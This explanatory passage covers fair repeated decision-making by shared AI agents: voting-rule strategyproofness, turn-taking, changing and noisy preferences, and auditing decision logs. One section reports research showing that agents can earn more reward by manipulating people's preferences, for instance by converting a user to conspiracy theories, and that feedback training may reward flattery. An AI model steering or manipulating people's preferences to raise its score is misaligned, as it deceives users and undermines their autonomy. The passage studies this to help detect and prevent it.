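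Lackner and colleagues conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it first appears. They also proved that, for most of these rules, working out whether free-riding will help the voter is computationally hard, and doing so requires knowing how everyone will vote on every issue. But the risk of being worse off is a weak deterrent, because only 3.7 percent of the lies that made any difference hurt the liar and the rest helped. When a group decides issues one at a time and the votes are known, the effect of a particular lie is also easy to calculate, so software acting for one stakeholder could check many lies very quickly.

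Social pressure may work better, because people in a small group will notice if a friend votes against the pizzeria every week and then happily eats there. If the assistant keeps the ballots secret, a would-be free rider knows less about which options are sure to win, but the others can't spot the lie.

### Lies that pay now and lies that pay later

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get more of what they truly want by misreporting. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) point out in *Temporal Elections* that plain approval voting in each round is strategyproof. Rounds don't affect each other, and within a round, an honest ballot already gives a voter's preferred options all the support one ballot can give.

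They also proved that no deterministic rule that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off voter is strategyproof, even if everyone approves exactly one option per round. Their example uses the same preferences as the one with A, B and C. Suppose the rule picks X and then B's choice when everyone is honest. A could instead hide their wish for X in the first round and vote honestly in the second. The only way to give all three voters a win according to their reported votes is now to pick X and then A's favourite, so A gets what they want in both rounds.

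A weaker requirement is that lying should improve neither a voter's best possible result nor their worst possible one. Rules that maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter can fail even this if voters may leave a round blank, because a blank ballot makes a voter look worse off. If everyone approves at least one option in every round, such a rule meets the requirement when it breaks ties by a fixed order of voters. Elkind and colleagues suggest treating someone with no opinion as approving every option rather than none. An assistant that treats blank ballots this way removes an easy form of manipulation.

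Borodin and Lueger studied a different weakening, *online strategyproofness*. It means that a voter can't gain in the current round by lying in that round, given everyone else's votes and everything that happened before. They proved that many rules with memory meet this condition:

| Rule | Resists lies that pay in the same round | Resists lies that pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting in each round | Yes | Yes |
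| Adding up voters' weights, as in Perpetual PAV | Yes | No |
| Method of Equal Shares, with no fallback if it stops early | Yes | No |
| Sequential Phragmén | Yes | No |
| Voters take turns deciding | Yes | Yes |

A voter who cares only about tonight's dinner has no reason to lie. The weights, budgets and loads are already fixed when a round begins, so withdrawing support from a losing option doesn't change the winner, and withdrawing it from a winning option can only make that option lose.

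Online strategyproofness is enough if people care little about the future or can't predict it. But a group of friends who eat together every week can usually predict quite a lot, and they balance over time because they care about the whole year, so online strategyproofness doesn't solve the main problem for them.

### What honest voters can still count on

Honest voters keep some protection even when others misreport their preferences. Under a rule that satisfies proportional justified representation (PJR), such as sequential Phragmén, each honest voter counts as a group of one. If they like at least one option in every round, a voter in a group of n people is guaranteed an outcome they like in at least 1/n of the rounds, rounded down, whatever the others report. For example, if three friends choose twelve dinners together, an honest friend gets at least four dinners they like.

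Larger groups are less secure, because the rule treats voters as a group only if their ballots agree. If five of ten voters truly agree on everything for 100 rounds, they can claim 50 wins together. If they hide their agreement to free-ride, the general guarantee falls to 10 wins, the number any one of them could claim alone. *Online Temporal Voting* leaves open whether any actual rule would give such a group so few wins.

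Nobody knows whether a rule for repeated decisions can be fully strategyproof and also guarantee proportional representation. Dominik Peters showed that no rule for electing a committee can do both, even for a very weak form of proportionality. Borodin and Lueger think the same may be true of repeated decisions.

### Taking turns as a dictator

In the long run, simple turn-taking comes close to having both properties. Theorists call it a *serial dictatorship* because the person whose turn it is decides alone. Past votes don't affect the order of turns, so a voter gains nothing by looking neglected.

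The rule can fail in short sequences. Suppose there are four voters and two rounds, and voters 3 and 4 always agree. They make up half the group, so they can claim one win, but voters 1 and 2 decide both rounds. Over time the shortfall becomes less important. Each complete cycle gives every member of a group a turn, so after q cycles the group has at least q/(q + 1) of the wins that PJR entitles it to:

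| Complete cycles | Minimum share of a group's claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

With three voters, it never falls short at all, by the limit that Hazon and colleagues proved for turn-taking.

Its weakness is that the dictator may pick something nobody else likes, which explains its poor results in Chandak and colleagues' simulations. A builder could make this less likely by asking each round's dictator to list every option they would accept, then letting the others choose from that list by approval voting. This wouldn't give anyone a reason to lie, because an honest dictator is sure to get an option they would accept, and the others face an ordinary approval vote that doesn't affect later rounds.

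For a small group that will stay together for a long time, this version is a good choice if lying is a serious concern. If the members trust each other or may not stay together long, sequential Phragmén gives better protection.

### Do past wins still count after someone changes their mind?

People can also make a record misleading without lying. Suppose Ana likes restaurant X, Ben likes restaurant Y, and their assistant chooses the next restaurant to suit whoever has had fewer good dinners. After five dinners at X and three at Y, it is Ben's turn. Ana then becomes vegetarian and wants only restaurant Z, which Ben dislikes.

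| How the record treats earlier dinners | Ana | Ben | Whose turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each person's tastes at the time | 5 | 3 | Ben |
| By each person's tastes now | 0 | 3 | Ana |
| Both start again from zero | 0 | 0 | Tie |

If the assistant judges past dinners by people's current tastes, Ana gets the next three dinners before she and Ben are even. That seems unfair to Ben, since Ana enjoyed those five dinners at the time. It would also invite a new kind of lie, because anyone who had been satisfied often could erase that record by claiming their tastes had changed.

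Judging each dinner by people's tastes at the time is therefore a sensible default, but this approach works less well for decisions with lasting effects. If a team adopts Ana's favourite software for three years and she comes to hate it after three months, recording a single win on the day of the decision overstates how well she has fared. The agent could instead record a win or a loss every month, based on her current view. This gives people more to gain by falsely claiming to be dissatisfied, so it is worth doing only when a lot is at stake. A win should also not count if the person wanted the outcome only because the agent had misinformed them.

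*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow her earlier wish or her present one.

### Real change or noise

The agent has to establish that a preference has changed before deciding how to respond to the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each question described the patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

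The researchers planned five sessions for each participant, with up to three days between sessions and 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

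The researchers also fitted a simple model of each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants differed in how their choices changed:

- The most consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired.
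- Others gave inconsistent answers, but the models of their choices stayed much the same from session to session.
- The least consistent people kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

This instability makes preferences harder to learn. AI models that were each trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

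Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a genuine change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention, but that people's choices alone are often not enough to tell the two apart. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over about two weeks, so the study doesn't show how much doctors' views vary or how far anyone's values shift over years.

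Noise in reported preferences can also make unfairness look smaller than it is. Suppose a group makes 100 choices between two options, and one person truly gets their way 80 times and another 20 times. If each of their reports has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors don't affect the outcomes, they will have about 74 and 26 recorded wins. The recorded gap is then about 48 instead of 60, so an agent that balances recorded wins will correct too little.

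The agent can estimate the noise by repeating questions. If someone gives different answers within ten minutes, their values probably haven't changed. The agent can compare how often that happens with how often answers differ between months, and treat only the excess as possible change. It can then ask the person directly before it alters their recorded preferences. This process causes delay, so Ana may get a few more steak dinners before the assistant updates her preferences.

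### The incentive to change what people want

The example of twelve dinners shows how strongly a score can reward an agent for making people's preferences more alike, the danger that Klassen and colleagues warned about. If the assistant persuades the friend who likes Y to like X before the first dinner, it can book X every time and please everyone:

| Score | Best result with tastes as they are | Result if all three like X |
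|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 36 |
| Minimum | 6 | 12 |
| Product | 256 | 1,728 |

Even if the persuasion takes three dinners to work, the counts are 12, 12 and 9, and their product is 1,296, still five times the best score the agent could get by accommodating the friends' differences. The agent's incentive to persuade is strongest when it is scored by the product, even though the product is supposed to protect the minority.

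Carroll and colleagues studied this problem by extending the Markov decision process to include the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change that state, and the reward for each action depends on it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him the same content. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it earns the most points by converting him.

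Planning further ahead gives an agent time for slower kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them. But it can also reveal costs, as with clickbait, which gets clicks today and drives users away later. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of cases that if permanently changing someone's preferences leads to a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will do it. An agent that balances how it treats people over a year has to plan far ahead, so its builder can't avoid this problem by limiting how far ahead it plans.

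They then compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count when a person's preferences can change:

| What the agent maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Everything, by the person's final preferences | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections don't count |
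| Everything, by the person's initial preferences | Locks in old preferences |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Satisfaction at the current step only | Misses long-term harm, as with clickbait |
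| Everything, by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| Only results that are no worse than doing nothing, by every preference the person could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

None of them works in every case. Judging the dinners by initial tastes, for instance, removes the reward for persuading the third friend to like X, because dinners there would never count in that friend's favour. But if the friend comes to like X without persuasion, the assistant will keep booking dinners at Y that nobody wants. The first row is also the default suggested above for recording past dinners. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes risky when an agent that can influence people's tastes tries to maximise the result.

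A partial solution is to keep the two tasks apart. The builder could bar the assistant that books the restaurants from promoting any of them, and have someone else ask the friends about their tastes. The builder can also watch for warning signs, such as preferences that become more alike soon after the agent starts work. Watching for these signs won't catch subtle influence, and the tasks can't be kept apart for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change how people think.

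Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reward this kind of influence, because people rate a response after reading it, when flattery or missing information may already have affected them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested the preference models that developers use to train AI assistants on 3,600 artificial conversations, such as ones in which a user left a value judgement to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several responses to each conversation, and a preference model picked the best. The model's preferences show more clearly when it has more responses to choose from.

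The preference model did not strongly favour responses that could disempower the user, although raw user feedback had suggested that it might. This is mildly reassuring, but *Who's in Charge?* cautions that standard training may not reliably reduce such responses if the training data mostly reflects how satisfied people are in the moment. The test also involved one user at a time, so it doesn't cover an agent that could gain by making a group's members more alike.

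### Updating preferences without settling old claims

People's values will change even if an agent doesn't influence them, so the agent needs a practical way to keep up. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a jury system in which training first finds a small set of basic reward functions that capture how people's preferences vary. Each juror is then a weighted mixture of these functions. To add a new person, the developers only have to estimate that person's weights, and earlier research suggests that as few as ten comparisons can be enough.

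The basic functions stay fixed, which makes updates easy. But if people start to care about something that hardly affected anyone's choices in the original data, there may be no mixture of these functions that can represent it. The outcome also depends on how jurors are chosen. In Freedman's trial version, every period has equal representation on the jury, so people with older values keep a share of the vote. A sliding window, which she also proposes, eventually drops them.

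The jury votes on each decision separately and keeps no record of whose preferences earlier decisions satisfied. From an update of this kind, the assistant could learn that Ana now wants Z, but not whether she should start with five past wins or none. The friends should agree on that rule before anyone's tastes change, because afterwards each will know which rule gets them their choice at the next dinner.

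## Checking a running agent for fairness over time

Even if the friends agree on their rules in advance, someone still has to check whether the assistant follows them. An auditor can do this from a log of its decisions:

1. Before opening the log, write down who the stakeholders are, what counts as good treatment and how large a shortfall counts as a failure. An auditor who picks the measure afterwards can often find one that the agent passes.
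2. Choose the assessment times, including some that the agent couldn't have predicted.
3. Calculate every stakeholder's record at each of those times, including people who left or got nothing.
4. Work out what a majority vote, a rota and a random choice would have given the same people.
5. Look for individuals, and groups with similar wishes, who keep losing.

### Twelve decisions with equal totals

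Suppose three teams, A, B and C, share an agent that can take on one large job a week. Every team submits a job every week, and over twelve weeks the agent chooses jobs from the teams in this order: C, C, A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, C, C.

| Team | Turns | Longest wait | Average wait | Three-week windows with a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 9 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 3 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 9 of 10 |
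| C | 4 | **8 weeks** | 2.7 weeks | 4 of 10 |

The totals are equal, but C got nothing from week 3 to week 10. Checking the running totals every four weeks would not reveal this. The totals for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 2 after week 4, then 3, 3 and 2 after week 8, and 4, 4 and 4 after week 12, so nobody is more than one turn behind at any check. If the auditor counts each four-week period separately, C's total for weeks 5 to 8 is zero.

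Under a rota, no team would wait more than two weeks. If the agent chose at random each week, a given team would have about a 9 percent chance of waiting eight weeks or more at some point. The auditor can also keep the totals fixed and shuffle the order. Some team waits eight weeks in only 3 percent of the possible orders, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The auditor still has to find the cause, which might be harmless. For example, a late supplier may have held up C's jobs in those weeks.

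A majority vote is not a useful baseline here, because each team would vote for its own job. It is more useful for the three friends. If the friend who likes Y got two of twelve dinners there, that is more than they would have got under majority rule but only half as many as under the rota.

### How often and how regularly

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, proposed six measures of turn-taking. The standard of comparison is *perfect alternation*, in which each of n parties gets exactly one turn in any n consecutive rounds. The measures look at every run of n consecutive rounds, score each one and average the scores. When every round has a single winner, their main measure gives each window a score of

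(number of different winners / n)²

In the log above, two of the ten windows include all three teams and eight include only two, so the average is 0.56. A rota scores 1 and random choice scores 0.53 on average. The agent's totals are equal, but it rotated among the teams hardly better than random choice would have. Since this score describes the whole group, the auditor also needs each team's figures to see who lost out.

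In their other paper on turn-taking, Papadopoulos and colleagues give each party two scores. The *frequency* score compares the party's number of turns with an equal share. The *regularity* score compares its average wait with n − 1, the wait under perfect alternation, by dividing the smaller number by the larger. These scores are much faster to calculate than the window measures (about 20 times faster with ten parties), and across 30 sets of results the two methods ranked the groups almost identically.

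However, a long wait may barely change the regularity score. All three teams score 1 for frequency. For regularity, A and B score 0.80, and C scores only slightly lower, at 0.75, despite its eight-week wait. Each team lost eight weeks in total, so its average wait depends only on how many waits those weeks are divided into, counting back-to-back turns as a wait of zero. Over a long log, the number of turns therefore almost completely determines the average wait. The sequence ABBAABBA scores 0.78 for regularity, compared with 1 for ABABABAB, but only because of how it starts and ends. Repeated a hundred times, it scores close to 1. An auditor who cares about long waits should measure the longest one directly.

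### Learners that looked fair

The table below shows the main window measure for the learning agents described earlier, which compete for a single prize. In this version, each agent could see who had won the previous episode. The last two columns express the scores as a number of agents. A value of 2 means the group did as well as one in which two agents alternate perfectly and the rest never get a turn.

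| Agents | Score, learned | Score, random | Equivalent number alternating, learned | Equivalent number alternating, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

With five agents, the group's turn-taking score was only about a quarter of the random baseline, even though total rewards looked very fair, with the lowest at 96 percent of the highest. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a version with a neural network on three agents, and it did no better.

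Random play also produces nearly equal totals. When two agents acted at random, the one with fewer wins had 97 percent as many as the other, so equal totals are weak evidence that anyone is taking turns. The ratio of the lowest total to the highest can also mislead. The researchers calculated it only among agents that had received something, because a single zero would make it zero however evenly the others shared. An auditor who did the same would leave out anyone who had received nothing, and so miss the worst-treated people.

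No central agent coordinated these learners, so the results don't measure how well a shared assistant would take turns. They show that an audit based on totals can pass a system that does worse than chance.

### Searching for neglected groups

Checking individuals is easy, but a group may keep losing even though each member wins occasionally. Twenty people can form more than a million groups, and the representation conditions for voting rules apply to all of them.

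Elkind and colleagues proved that checking a finished sequence of decisions against justified representation, or either of its two stronger versions, is coNP-complete, even with only two options per round. Confirming a violation is quick if someone names the neglected group, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that no such group exists. One of their proofs shows that the task can be as hard as finding a large set of people in a social network who all know each other.

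Some cases are manageable:

- There are few stakeholders, as in most groups that would share an assistant.
- There are few rounds and few options.
- People never stop approving an option once they have approved it. This can happen if tastes are stable and new restaurants open but none close.
- There are two options per round, everyone approves at least one, and the auditor checks only basic justified representation. Anyone with no wins must then have wanted the losing option every time, so it is enough to count these people.

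For larger groups, the auditor can check a stricter condition, which is surprisingly easier. *Extended justified representation+*, from *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, is quick to check, and the check names a neglected group if it finds one. Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, goes further with a condition called FJR+, which implies all three of the earlier ones. With n stakeholders, the auditor repeats these steps for each number of wins β = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

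1. Collect everyone with fewer than β wins.
2. For each round, find the largest number of these people who approved the same option.
3. Add up these numbers. If the total is more than n × β, the log fails, because at least one of these people should have had β wins.

Two extra rules cover totals of exactly n × β. One group per value of β is enough, because adding another person with few wins can't lower the total.

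Suppose six of ten people got nothing in four rounds, and the largest group among the six that agreed had 4, 3, 3 and 2 people in those rounds. These sizes add up to 12, which is more than 10 × 1, so the log fails the check even though the six never all agreed in any round.

The three teams' full log passes this check because the order of decisions doesn't affect the result. But the check fails on the log up to the end of week 10, when C had only two wins. With β = 3, C is the only team in the group, and its total of 10 is more than 3 × 3, so the check identifies C. An auditor who cares about waiting should therefore also run the check on the early part of the log.

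A failure isn't always the agent's fault, because an agent that can't see future preferences can't always satisfy even extended justified representation. C's case is clearer because a weaker condition entitles a single team to a third of the rounds, and sequential Phragmén would have met that condition after every week.

Hazon and colleagues found that most of their checks are coNP-complete when the log contains rankings instead of approvals, even with only three or four options, though a stricter condition is again sometimes easier to check.

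### The missing university

An auditor can detect some unfair treatment only by comparing many answers. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, a chatbot helps secondary school students find degree courses. Education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions have told it what they would like its answers to include. When a student who enjoys playing and thinking about video games asks what to study, the chatbot lists the country's top three computer science degrees and leaves out a university with a good game design course. Leaving it out once is defensible because the list has only three places, but the university could reasonably complain if it were left out every time.

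To test the complaint, the auditor has to find the questions for which the university was suitable, and someone other than the chatbot should judge suitability. Suppose six universities were suitable each time and the chatbot listed three. If it chose at random, it would leave out a given university half the time, and the chance of leaving it out ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. Ten omissions in a row would therefore justify looking for a cause. They wouldn't prove unfairness, because the other courses may be better, and giving students good advice is more important than publicizing universities equally.

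The auditor can also look for patterns across universities. Bachmann and colleagues mention a bias towards large institutions at the expense of small, specialised ones. Each small university might still appear occasionally, so the auditor would see this bias only in the group's combined record.

An auditor who can run the chatbot as well as read its log can also ask it the same question with and without one stakeholder's stated preferences. They can then count how often stating the preferences made the answer worse for that stakeholder.

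### Rules about sequences of events

An auditor may also want to check rules such as "no team waits more than four weeks". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) describe a method for this in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, which expands on their 2025 workshop paper. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". A language model then labels the events at each step of the log, and an ordinary program works out what still has to happen for the agent to comply.

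In the log of the three teams, C has its second turn in week 2, so the rule requires another by week 7. When week 7 passes without one, the program reports a violation and lists the steps that led to it. The rule needs a deadline because no finite log can violate "every team eventually gets a turn". The missing turn could still come after the log ends.

The researchers tested the method on logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments. The method found violations more accurately than language models that judged the whole log themselves, even when a small model did the labelling. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests they had trouble reasoning about the sequence. In a separate test with a simple rule, "A happens and later B", smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about ten steps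 apart. The strongest models handled that rule well but had similar trouble with more complex ones.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the same program, given perfect labels, produced the correct answers. Newer models may also be better judges. Even so, it makes sense to leave the counting to a program that does it exactly.

The method can already check maximum waits and requirements about order. It can't compare totals that grow without limit, and Alamdari and colleagues leave quantitative properties such as fairness to future work. To check those, an auditor needs the calculations described above.

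### What the log leaves out

For an audit, the agent should log every request, including the ones it turned down, and the options it had at the time. A list of decisions alone wouldn't show whether C had any jobs to submit from week 3 to week 10, and if it had none, its long wait did no harm. People who have given up asking will still look as if they wanted nothing, so the auditor should also talk to some of them.

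A complete record of what people wanted can be sensitive. Restaurant requests may reveal someone's religion or health, and a workplace agent's log may show who asked for time off. The organisation can replace names with codes and give the auditor only the data needed for the agreed measures. In a group of three, though, codes hide very little, so the stakeholders may prefer to keep the log private and run the calculation themselves.

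The result of a fairness check also depends on who sets the standard. A company that wanted its agent to pass could choose to count turns, while team C would choose to measure the longest wait. Alamdari and colleagues cite surveys of AI auditing that found no widely adopted standards, limited access to models and data, and little involvement of the people harmed. They also warn that the choice of rules reflects whose interests come first. A small group can agree on the measure before the agent starts work. For systems that affect the public, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.
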